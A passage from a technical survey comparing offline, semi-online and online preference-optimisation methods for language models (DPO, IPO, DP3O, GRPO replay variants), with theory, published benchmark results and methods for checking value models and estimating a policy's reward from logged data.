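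PVO instead fits the difference in totals. A value function implies the reward $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ at each step, as in inverse preference learning. Adding these rewards along two trajectories $y$ and $y'$ gives the value alignment loss:

$$L_{\text{VA}} = \big(r_Q(y) - r_Q(y') - \hat r(y) + \hat r(y')\big)^2.$$

With no discount, the prompt's value cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as it does in DPO. If the advantages are $\tau$ times the policy's log-ratios, the objective becomes the squared loss that regresses the gap between the pair's log-ratios towards the difference in their estimated rewards.

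The theorem assumes that the reward, transition and value models can each represent the truth, and that one behaviour policy produced all the trajectories independently. It also requires uniform coverage, with a coefficient $C$ that covers every policy the value model could produce. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy, PVO then needs on the order of

$$\frac{C^2\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C^2V_{\max}^2H^2\log(|\mathcal P||\mathcal F|H/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{unlabelled trajectory pairs}.$$

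Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$, $|\mathcal P|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the sizes of the reward, transition and value classes, and $\kappa$ is large when raters are nearly unanimous. Kang and Oh compare this with two earlier algorithms that need the log to cover only one good policy. One requires too much computation to be practical, and the other, APPO, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ unlabelled trajectories. PVO gets a fast rate from a practical algorithm by assuming much better coverage.

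All the experiments use simulated control tasks, with no language models. On eight Meta-World robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons, PVO had a higher average success rate than five other methods, including APPO and IQL with a learned reward. The labels came from the simulator's true rewards, so they included no human disagreement. The implementation differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It uses IQL's expectile loss for $V$ and advantage-weighted regression for the policy, and needs no transition model.

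The value alignment loss also improved two other algorithms when it replaced their temporal-difference losses. Kang and Oh suggest that bootstrapping passes reward-model errors from step to step, while their loss spreads them over the trajectory. If so, the benefit would probably be smaller for text with a single final reward, since Monte Carlo targets already avoid bootstrapping.

### How the loss, the normalising policy and the sampling policy matter

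*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and similar methods without deriving them from a reward formula. It treats each method as minimising a loss on the difference between two values of $\log(\pi/\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a normalising policy. DPO and IPO use the reference policy for $\nu$. Other methods omit $\nu$, which is the same as using a uniform policy.

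The analysis assumes that all log-probabilities are bounded, that one policy in the class minimises the expected loss on every pair, and that the log covers this policy well enough for errors on logged responses to limit errors on its own. The bound on the learned policy's distance from this target then gets worse with poorer coverage and with a flatter loss. (Bounded log-probabilities exclude Song and colleagues' example, in which the reference policy never writes the third response.)

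Each design choice affects a different part of the bound. The sampling policy determines coverage, so collecting more varied responses can help even if the loss function stays the same. The normalising policy determines the target, which is the usual penalised optimum when the normalising policy is the reference policy. Without a normalising policy, the target no longer favours text that is likely under the reference policy. The loss function determines the curvature. A squared loss has constant curvature, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between log-ratios grows, so a policy with a tiny excess loss can still have a large error.

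In a test on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, the average gap at the end of training was 73 with DPO and 4.7 with the squared loss. The corresponding curvatures were 0.0007 and 2, before scaling by the loss's coefficient. DPO's quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss stayed stable. Normalising by the reference policy gave a small but consistent benefit with the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues tried only three coefficients, all between 0.1 and 1, whereas Tang and colleagues found that most losses other than the squared one did best near 10, so DPO's collapse may depend partly on tuning.

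### When a user or a tool replies

The upper bound of $e^{1/\tau}$ on the density ratio relies on deterministic transitions, which make the intermediate values cancel along a response, leaving only the final reward and the prompt's value. When a user or tool replies unpredictably, the value also changes by chance, and these changes don't cancel.

Suppose an agent can call a tool that works half the time. Success ends the task with reward 1. After a failure, the agent can try again or give up with reward 0. The reference policy tries again half the time, and at $\tau = 1$ the optimal policy does so 67% of the time. Ten failures in a row are about 19 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, although $e^{1/\tau}$ is only 2.7. The ratio grows with every further failure.

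The saving grace is that such runs of bad luck are rare. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that an event with probability $p$ under the optimal policy has probability at least

$$e^{-2.75H/\tau}\;p^{\,1+6H/\tau}$$

under the reference policy, where $H$ is the effective horizon and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. So the reference policy may cover rare events much worse than common ones, but only down to this limit.

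Liu's sample sizes are for a finite problem with $K$ state-action pairs and observed rewards, not comparisons. If the data cover the optimal policy with a largest ratio of $C$, every method needs on the order of

$$\frac{KCH^3}{\epsilon\max(\epsilon,\tau)}$$

samples on some problems when $\epsilon$ is small. A pessimistic version of soft value iteration matches this up to logarithmic factors on a fixed dataset of independent samples, provided $\tau \ge 1.4H$. With data from the reference policy and no coverage assumption, the requirement grows as $(1/\epsilon)^{1+6H/\tau}$ in the same range. At $\tau = 2H$ the exponent is 4, so halving the error could take 16 times as much data.

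These results are far from language-model practice. At $\tau \ge 1.4H$ the optimal policy makes no action more than about twice as likely as the reference policy does. Developers usually set $\tau$ much lower relative to the reward. $K$ would also be enormous for text if each partial conversation were a separate state.

Liu also shows how a method without pessimism can fail at low $\tau$. In the example, a common action succeeds three-quarters of the time, while each of many rare actions succeeds half the time. Each rare action appears about once in the log, so many of them have a logged success rate of 100%. A method that uses these logged averages without discounting them puts at least half its probability on such actions, and on average loses at least 9% of the largest possible return. The pessimistic method avoids this by discounting averages based on a single attempt. An agent with many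 rarely used tools could face the same problem.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

Good records are enough to check the assumptions about sampling. They show whether both responses in a pair came from the same model, whether that model was the reference policy, and what probability it gave each response. Repeating an identical tool call shows whether the reply varies.

With those probabilities, a developer can also check whether the trained policy gives probability to responses that the behaviour policy cannot produce. If it does not, the average of $\pi/\mu$ over logged responses should be 1. In the three-response example the average is 0.14, because the other 86% of the probability went to the unlogged response. This check is unreliable for long texts because their importance weights vary so much.

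Huang and colleagues note that a developer can measure $V_{\max}$ and control it by clipping. During training, the developer can also easily compute the gaps and curvature that Agarwal and colleagues report. If the reward is linear in fixed features, the developer can check which directions the logged pairs cover. Repeated ratings of the same pairs can reveal departures from the Bradley-Terry model, such as raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

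A developer can't tell from the log alone whether it covers the optimal policy, because nobody knows that policy. They also can't confirm that the network can represent the true reward. A poor fit on held-out comparisons is evidence that it can't, but a good fit shows only that the network predicts preferences between responses like those in the log.

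## Stability and sample efficiency compared

Coverage theory predicts that training on a fixed log can fail, but not how often it fails in practice or what it would take to prevent this. Experiments that run several methods on the same model and data give better evidence on these questions, though how the methods rank depends on what the researchers measure.

### What to count

A method is stable across seeds if runs that differ only in random choices, such as the order of the data, end with similar scores. It is stable across hyperparameters if its score changes little when a developer changes settings such as $\tau$ or the learning rate. It is stable over training time if longer training doesn't undo its gains. A method can be stable in one of these senses but not another. If every run reaches the same peak and then collapses in the same way, the method is stable across seeds but still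 hard to use, because it is unstable over training time. Published scores often don't show the collapse, because researchers usually evaluate the best saved copy of the model instead of the last one.

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves for a given amount of a resource, such as human labels, logged responses, newly generated responses or computing time. Suppose one method reaches a target score with 10,000 human labels and generates no new responses, while another needs 2,000 labels and 200,000 new responses. At $1 per label and 1 cent per response, the first costs $10,000 and the second $4,000. If the task needs long reasoning and each response costs 10 cents, the second costs $22,000.

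*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) lists per-prompt resource use separately for three methods that repeatedly generate responses, have a model judge them and train on the results.

| Method | New responses | Judge calls | Policy-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| INPO | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| DENPO | 8 | 16 | 2 |

INPO generates half as many responses as XPO but makes more judge calls. DENPO has the lowest or joint lowest number of both, but it trains the policy twice.

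### The comparisons of 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which DPO minimises its loss while putting 90% of the probability on a response that the reference policy never generates. Song and colleagues analyse this failure more generally.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found a clear advantage for online training and tested several possible reasons. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred response from a pair, but worse at writing good responses.

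Calandriello and colleagues showed that moving IPO online changes its goal as well as its data. Offline IPO looks for a policy whose responses beat those of the behaviour policy. Online IPO looks for a policy that holds up against itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi \mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p(y \succ \pi \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a random response from $\pi$.

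The difference between offline and online IPO matters when the logged responses are poor. Suppose almost every logged response has a Bradley-Terry score of 0, while two much better responses have scores of 3 and 4. Against the log, these two win 95.3% and 98.2% of the time, so offline IPO has a win-rate difference of only 0.03 to separate them. Against a policy that writes each of them half the time, they win 38% and 62% of the time, a difference of 0.23. Online IPO therefore still separates good responses when nearly all of them beat the logged ones. DPO's goal need not change in this way, because if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the usual penalised optimum is a stationary point of both the offline and the online version.

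### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how recent the training responses were. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, and after every $s$ updates the researchers replace the generating copy with the trained one. At $s = 1$ this is online DPO. At $s = \infty$ every response comes from the starting model, so this is offline DPO on a very favourable kind of log. To provide the reward in every setting, a program checked mathematics answers and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored replies to ordinary user requests.

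They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for mathematics and for user requests. GPT-4o judged the answers in the last two columns.

| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | **58.9** | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
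| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | **39.6** | **62.8** | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | **54.3** |

(The paper's main table for user requests appears to have two column headings swapped, judging by a later table that repeats some of the numbers.)

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500, but only about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. For user requests, training was too unstable to use when the generating copy was refreshed every 100 updates ($s = 100$). That experiment had only 1,000 prompts, and the model went through all of them every 32 updates, so each copy would have generated responses for about three passes through the prompts. The Arena-Hard score also fell by seven points at $s = 10$, although the two settings were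 within a point of each other under an older GPT-4 judge.

Semi-online training still generates new responses throughout, but it reduces waiting time because the copy of the model that generates them can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ updates in parallel.

Online training had its own instabilities. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, though Lanchantin and colleagues found that this happened less with a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser, a constant that stops it from taking full-sized steps when the gradient is close to zero. In mathematics, responses became very short if the reference policy stayed fixed, and the reward fell too. For user requests, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The variety of the model's word choices also collapsed in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. The study couldn't have detected a collapse in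 offline DPO, where none appeared, because it measured variety on the generated responses, which in that case came from the starting model.

They also chose checkpoints by their length-normalised reward on held-out prompts. The scores in the table therefore show how good each method can get, but give little information about what happens when training runs too long. The scores also don't measure damage to other skills. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3.

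All these rewards were automatic, so the experiments don't show how much new responses help when each judgement is expensive. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO with fixed budgets of labels, but for a model that predicts protein structures. Each label was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a prediction matched the known structure. The study spread each budget over several rounds, sampling from the latest model each time.

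With 100 labels or fewer, online DPO did worse than keeping the best tenth of the original model's samples, which scored about 0.60. With 1,000 labels, online DPO reached about 0.71, still slightly below the score of about 0.73 for a method that steers the model's sampling without retraining it.

### DPO, IPO and the effect of model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models using the same code and data. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives GSM8K accuracy. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response.

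| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | **34.5** | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | **85.8** |
| GRPO, token-level loss | 32.5 | **58.0** | – |

IPO leads DPO by three points at 1.5 billion parameters and trails it by 2.5 at 7 billion. Both used a coefficient of 0.1, which pushes DPO towards much larger gaps between preferred and rejected responses than IPO, so these results compare default settings more than losses. When Tang, Guo and colleagues tuned each loss separately on summaries, their best results were similar.

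SimPO's rise from worst to best mostly reflects the large model learning to format its answers correctly, since the strict scoring marks an answer wrong if its format is wrong. Under a more lenient scorer, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 80.3 with supervised fine-tuning, 3.9 points higher than under strict scoring, and 80.9 with SimPO, 4.9 points lower.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs. As Li points out, it used a single model size, so it couldn't have shown the algorithms' ranking changing with size.

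In the study's first results, nearly every offline method had exactly the same accuracy for every seed because a bug left the order of the data unchanged. This made the methods look more stable than they were. With the bug fixed, three runs per method at 1.5 billion parameters gave standard deviations of 0.22 points for IPO, 0.61 for DPO and 1.77 for KTO. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, but IPO also varied less than DPO in a separate set of five runs (0.75 against 2.27).

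Those five runs belonged to a sweep of DPO and 19 alternatives, none of which did significantly better than DPO. The sweep could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points, because the best alternative led DPO by 4.1 points and even that wasn't significant after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. Twelve of the 20 methods had identical final losses for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their accuracies.

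GRPO scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters but took about six times as long to run as supervised fine-tuning. Its score was also sensitive to the exact loss, as two other versions scored 39.6% and 5.2%, compared with the 58.0% in the table. On the harder MATH problems, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another, so the advantage of online training on GSM8K did not carry over.

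*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares DPO and IPO on larger models and general conversation. Models trained on UltraFeedback with DPO had higher length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates than those trained with IPO, for both Mistral-7B (15.1% against 11.8%) and Llama-3-8B (18.2% against 14.4%).

How many labels a method needs also depends on how the response pairs are chosen. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several rules for deciding which responses to send for labelling. Two of them reached their best results with far fewer pairs than the others, whether training used DPO, IPO or SimPO. Another rule worked with DPO but did much worse with IPO and SimPO. Random selection worked well with IPO and SimPO, but only on large datasets.

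### Testing the explanations for the gap

The loss function can't be the main cause of the gap between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gap even when they used the same DPO loss for both, and replacing online DPO with GRPO changed little.

The effect of data quality is harder to isolate because a policy's responses improve as it trains, so online training has both better and fresher data. The 2024 experiments on the offline-online gap suggest that better data alone isn't enough to close the gap. A plausible reason is that excellent responses from another model contain few of the mistakes that the policy makes.

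Coverage seems a more convincing explanation if it can change during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO on batches sampled from the current policy. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and the next update has a smaller error. In the running example, the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the log with 90% worse responses is 7.3. If one round of training raises the better response's share to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.8 for the next batch. This improvement needs no deliberate exploration, and it is consistent with the finding that refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough in mathematics.

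A policy that ranks every logged pair correctly can still favour bad responses outside the log. Sampling fresh responses from the policy brings those mistakes into the training data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about ranking failures that fixed comparisons hide, and adds that online preference training is still limited by what the model produces. A good response that the policy almost never writes will be missing from the new data too.

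Zhang and colleagues propose the use of a separate reward model as a further cause. Iterative DPO, which alternates between generating responses and training on them, usually uses such a model to label the new responses, while offline DPO has only its own implicit rewards. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model was better at predicting preference probabilities and at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

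The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the preference data it learned from, so the difference must come from how the two models generalise. The reward model turns its summary of a response into a score with a single linear layer. DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every token and uses the whole output vocabulary, so it can fit noise much more easily. In an experiment with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model could memorise the labels and the reward model could not.

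### Preference distillation

If the reward model is part of the reason for the gap, a developer can use one without generating anything. Zhang and colleagues fit a reward model to the log, use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each pair is really better, and train the policy on a mixture of that estimate and the original label. They call this DP3O. With $p_\theta$ for the same probability according to DPO's implicit rewards, the loss for a pair is

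$$-\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p\,\big]\log p_\theta - (1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and the target gap for a pair with one label is infinite. With $\hat p = 0.73$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the target probability is 0.865 and the target gap is 18.6. Using the reward model therefore restores some of the regularisation that DPO lost by omitting it.

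The DP3O experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to stand in for the human judge. This model relabelled the helpful-and-harmless pairs and later scored the results. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The win rates average comparisons with the starting model and with the chosen responses in the log.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time, clean labels |
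|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | **59.6%** | **39.9%** | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | **72.7%** | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closes half of the win-rate gap between plain DPO and iterative DPO, and about a third of the reward gap. The paper calls its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, which somewhat overstates these results. DP3O takes 42% less time than iterative DPO and 68% more than plain DPO.

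The noisy labels reverse the order. Iterative DPO trains repeatedly on its reward model's preference labels, so it compounds that model's errors. At 45% noise, it performed far worse than the model it started from. Under DP3O, an uncertain reward model gives probabilities near one half, which have little effect on the policy. New responses therefore help only if their rewards are reliable.

Better labels can't close the whole gap, though. In the experiments on offline, semi-online and online DPO, the offline runs used the same answer checker and reward model as the online runs but still did much worse.

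DP3O's gains over DPO were modest on larger models. It raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, but didn't change the scores on MT-Bench, another set of judged conversations. That comparison didn't include iterative DPO.

### How long a generated response stays useful

Replay methods generate new responses and reuse some of them later. *ReFlow* (2026) explains that generating long responses takes up much of the time in online training, and that replay reduces how many the model has to generate. The paper also warns that replayed responses can bias training and slow it down, so generating fewer responses doesn't guarantee a shorter training time overall.

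*Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAPO, a method built around GRPO. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it succeed or all fail. BAPO drops those prompts from the current batch and fills the space in two ways. Every few steps, it generates new responses to problems the model used to fail and keeps the problems on which the model has improved. For problems of medium difficulty, it also reuses responses from the last three steps.

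The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. DAPO is a version of GRPO that keeps generating responses until it has enough prompts with mixed results. RePO adds stored responses to each batch.

| Method | Accuracy | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.9% | – |
| GRPO | 51.6% | 677,000 |
| RePO | 50.5% | 677,000 |
| DAPO | 54.2% | 1,921,000 |
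| BAPO | **56.0%** | 733,000 |

BAPO generated 8% more responses than GRPO but learned more from each one. It outperformed DAPO with well under half as many responses. RePO's result suggests that simply mixing in old responses doesn't help.

Ablations that removed one part at a time support this. On a number puzzle with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, BAPO scored 60.3% and GRPO 49.4%. Without the new responses to old problems, BAPO fell to 47.8%, below GRPO. Without the reused responses, it scored 51.6%. On geometry problems with diagrams, BAPO scored below GRPO when either part was removed. Reused responses therefore seem to help when combined with fresh attempts at hard problems, but not to replace them. Removing either part also makes batches smaller, which may account for some of the drop.

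Other replay methods also favour recent data. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that a language model's policy changes quickly with each update, so stored responses soon become stale and can destabilise training. They discard responses above a certain age, keep all fresh responses in every batch, and add stored ones with large positive or negative advantages. Their method beat GRPO and plain replay on five mathematics tests with three sizes of Qwen3. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a store in which each response's priority decays with age until the system deletes the response.

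An age limit of three steps seems to conflict with the mathematics runs in which DPO tolerated responses 100 updates old. The difference between the losses may explain this. DPO compares two responses and can use them regardless of their source, while GRPO corrects for policy changes with probability ratios that become less reliable as those changes grow. These stores hold recent responses from the model in training, so they are poor evidence about a year-old log from several other models.

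### The methods side by side

Yang and colleagues describe value-based methods and off-policy actor-critic training as largely unexplored for language models, so fair comparisons are scarce. Nobody appears to have trained all five families below on the same logged data with equal tuning. The memory column counts the models held in memory during policy training. Developers can often avoid loading the reference policy during training by computing and storing its probabilities beforehand.

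| Method | Data needed | Models in memory | New samples | Main instability | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Two: policy and reference | None | Logged responses can lose probability, and long training can undo the gains | Clearly improves the starting model but trails online DPO, in the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues |
| IPO | Pairs, ideally from one behaviour policy | Two: policy and reference | None | Weak separation of good responses when the log is poor; varied less across seeds than DPO in the runs by Li | Similar peak to DPO on summaries after tuning; **no fair comparison** on large models with both tuned |
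| Advantage weighting | Scored responses and estimated values | One or two: policy, sometimes reference | None in most versions; A-LoL used 280 to fit its values | A few responses dominate when $\tau$ is low | A-LoL roughly matched DPO on dialogue; **no fair comparison** with online training |
| Soft Bellman methods | Scored responses; one per prompt can be enough | Three: policy, value network and reference | None for DRO-V, DQO and OREO; ReVal generates throughout | Errors in the value distort the policy | DQO beat DPO on long mathematics solutions; **no fair comparison** on old logs from mixed models |
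| PPO with an offline critic | Scored responses for the critic, then prompts for the policy | Three for DVPO: policy, reference and frozen value model | Throughout policy training | Frozen values go out of date, and the policy can exploit them | DVPO roughly matched PPO on the same data; **no fair comparison** with offline methods at equal total cost |

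## Checking values and choosing a model without new samples

Nearly all the comparisons so far relied on new responses scored by a person, a program or a judge model. A developer who has only the log must judge both the value model and the trained policy from old labels. The developer can still generate new responses, and several of the checks below use them without new labels, so those checks require only computing time.

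### Testing the value model on held-out prompts

Before training, the developer should set aside some prompts together with all their responses. If responses to one prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the value model can memorise how hard that prompt is and appear accurate in testing. Near-duplicate prompts and turns from the same conversation cause the same problem when divided between the sets.

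The first test is calibration, in which the developer groups held-out positions by predicted value and compares each group's prediction with its average reward. Where the model predicts 0.7, about 70% of the responses should succeed. The sample size is the number of responses, not tokens, because all the tokens in a response share one outcome. If a group has 30,000 tokens from 100 responses, the standard error of its average reward is about 5 percentage points, not 0.3.

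This test suits values fitted directly to logged rewards, but not expectile or soft values, which should exceed the logged average. For a soft value, the developer can instead check on held-out responses that $V(x)$ equals $r(x,y) - \tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as it was trained to do.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher value. It should be measured both within and across prompts, and separately for each kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues found that DVPO's value model and an ordinary reward model had similar averages on a public benchmark, but very different scores in individual categories. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the value model scored 79.2% on reasoning and the reward model 65.4%, while on easy chat they scored 88.3% and 95.5% respectively.

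Accuracy should also improve towards the end of a response, as the outcome becomes clearer. For a prompt with a 60% success rate, predictions made before the response starts can't have an average squared error below 0.24, but once the final answer is visible the error should be close to zero. If the error hardly falls, the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the prompt.

Finally, the developer can leave one source of responses out of training and test on it. The nearest published example is a test of DVPO's value model on a different dataset. The model's ranking accuracy fell by about five percentage points, to 63.3%, while the accuracy of PPO's critic fell by three, to 57.5%. A trained policy is also a new source of responses, so the value model's accuracy on the different dataset is a better guide to how it will do on that policy's responses than its original accuracy.

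### Why good rankings don't guarantee good advantages

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A value model ignores the response and outputs 0.9 at every position for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones. It is perfectly calibrated, explains 64% of the variance in rewards, and ranks a random success above a random failure 90% of the time (counting ties as half). But its value never changes within a response, so one-step advantages are zero for every token except the last.

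In practice, a critic can have high explained variance and still rank next steps poorly. *VinePPO* measured explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 for PPO's critics, which normally counts as good. The researchers then sampled five next steps from the same partial solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 completions. For most of training, the critic picked the best step little more often than chance. Its errors were also larger later in a solution.

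Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether a critic's values rise and fall when the true values do. They took 64 mathematics prompts with eight responses each, marked nine positions in every response, and estimated the true value at each position from 128 completions. PPO's critic matched the direction of change in these estimates 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end. In one example, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's value rose slightly.

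Some disagreement comes from noise in the estimates, but removing the noisiest comparisons made little difference in a separate test with a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues then changed the critic to sum a change in log-odds at each token. The change raised directional accuracy in the fixed-policy test only from 50.7% to 52.7%, but it improved an 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 8.4 points over PPO. The main runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic supplies only a baseline, so better overall values probably explain much of the gain.

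Both tests need new completions from partial responses. Checking one value model on the scale of the *TPPO* experiment takes about 590,000 completions, which is feasible if a program can mark the answers but rarely feasible if people have to. A developer who can't run the test should prefer $\lambda$ near 1, which relies less on changes in value from token to token.

### Estimating a policy's reward

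A good value model doesn't guarantee a good policy, so the policy needs its own estimate. There are three standard ways to get one. With $\hat r$ for a fitted reward model and $w_i$ for the importance weight of logged response $i$, they are

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x_i,y)\big], \qquad \hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i,$$

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{direct}} + \frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

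The direct method samples responses from the new policy and averages the rewards that a reward model predicts for them. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is the importance-weighted average described earlier and needs no new responses. The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the importance-weighted logged data to correct the reward model's errors.

In the earlier arithmetic example, the behaviour policy is correct 60% of the time and the new policy 90%, so the new policy's true value is 0.9. The table shows what happens if the reward model mistakenly scores correct answers at 0.8 and incorrect ones at 0.1, and if the developer mistakenly sets every weight to 1.

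| Reward model | Weights | Direct | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either of its two components is right. If both are wrong, it isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the other two estimates, although it is in this example.

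Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt these estimators to rankings. A policy draws an ordered list of $K$ responses from $L$ candidates, and a rater puts the list in order of preference. The policy earns 1 if its first response is also the rater's favourite. Plain IPS weights each ordered list, but if the rater's favourite depends only on which responses are in the list, the weights can ignore the order. The resulting estimator, SetIPS, is

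$$\hat V_{\text{SetIPS}} = \frac1n\sum_i \frac{\nu(S_i|x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i|x_i)}\;\pi(a_i^*|S_i,x_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of responses shown, $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are its probabilities under the new and the logging policy, and $a_i^*$ is the favourite.

With only two candidates, every list contains both, so the set weight is always 1. Suppose the logging policy puts each response first half the time and the new policy puts the better one first 90% of the time. Plain IPS then uses weights of 1.8 and 0.2. If raters prefer the better response 73% of the time, both estimators average 0.68, but the standard deviation of a single term is 0.85 for IPS and 0.36 for SetIPS, so IPS would need almost six times as much data for the same precision.

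Like other importance-weighted estimators, these need the logging policy's probabilities and a log that covers the new policy's responses. SetIPS also fails if raters favour whichever response appears first on the screen.

In simulations with seven candidates, the doubly robust version of SetIPS was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form, and plain doubly robust estimation came second. When Bhargava and colleagues added noise to the reward model's features, the direct method became worse than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy. They also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt, treating Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluating mixtures of it with Llama 3. SetIPS did best for lists longer than two. For pairs, the direct method did well mainly because the true values were close to 0.5, so even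 guessing 0.5 every time would have been accurate.

These results apply to choosing from a short list, but an ordinary language model can write responses outside any list. The definition of success also has a weakness when $K$ is smaller than $L$, because both responses in a pair come from the policy under test. A policy that nearly always produces a mediocre response followed by a bad one can score as well as one that produces an excellent response followed by a good one.

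For agents that use tools, the estimate must also account for what the tools return. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on the log and running the new agent inside it. This needs no importance weights and works when the behaviour policy is unknown, but the simulator must be accurate in situations the logged agents may seldom have reached.

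### Effective sample size, and what it misses

The effective sample size shows how much information is left when a few large weights dominate the log:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 of 100 responses have weight 1 and one has weight 52, the weights sum to 151 and their squares to 2,803. The effective sample size is therefore $n_{\text{eff}} = 151^2/2803 \approx 8$, so the 100 responses carry about as much information as 8 equally weighted ones. The response with weight 52 accounts for about a third of the total weight.

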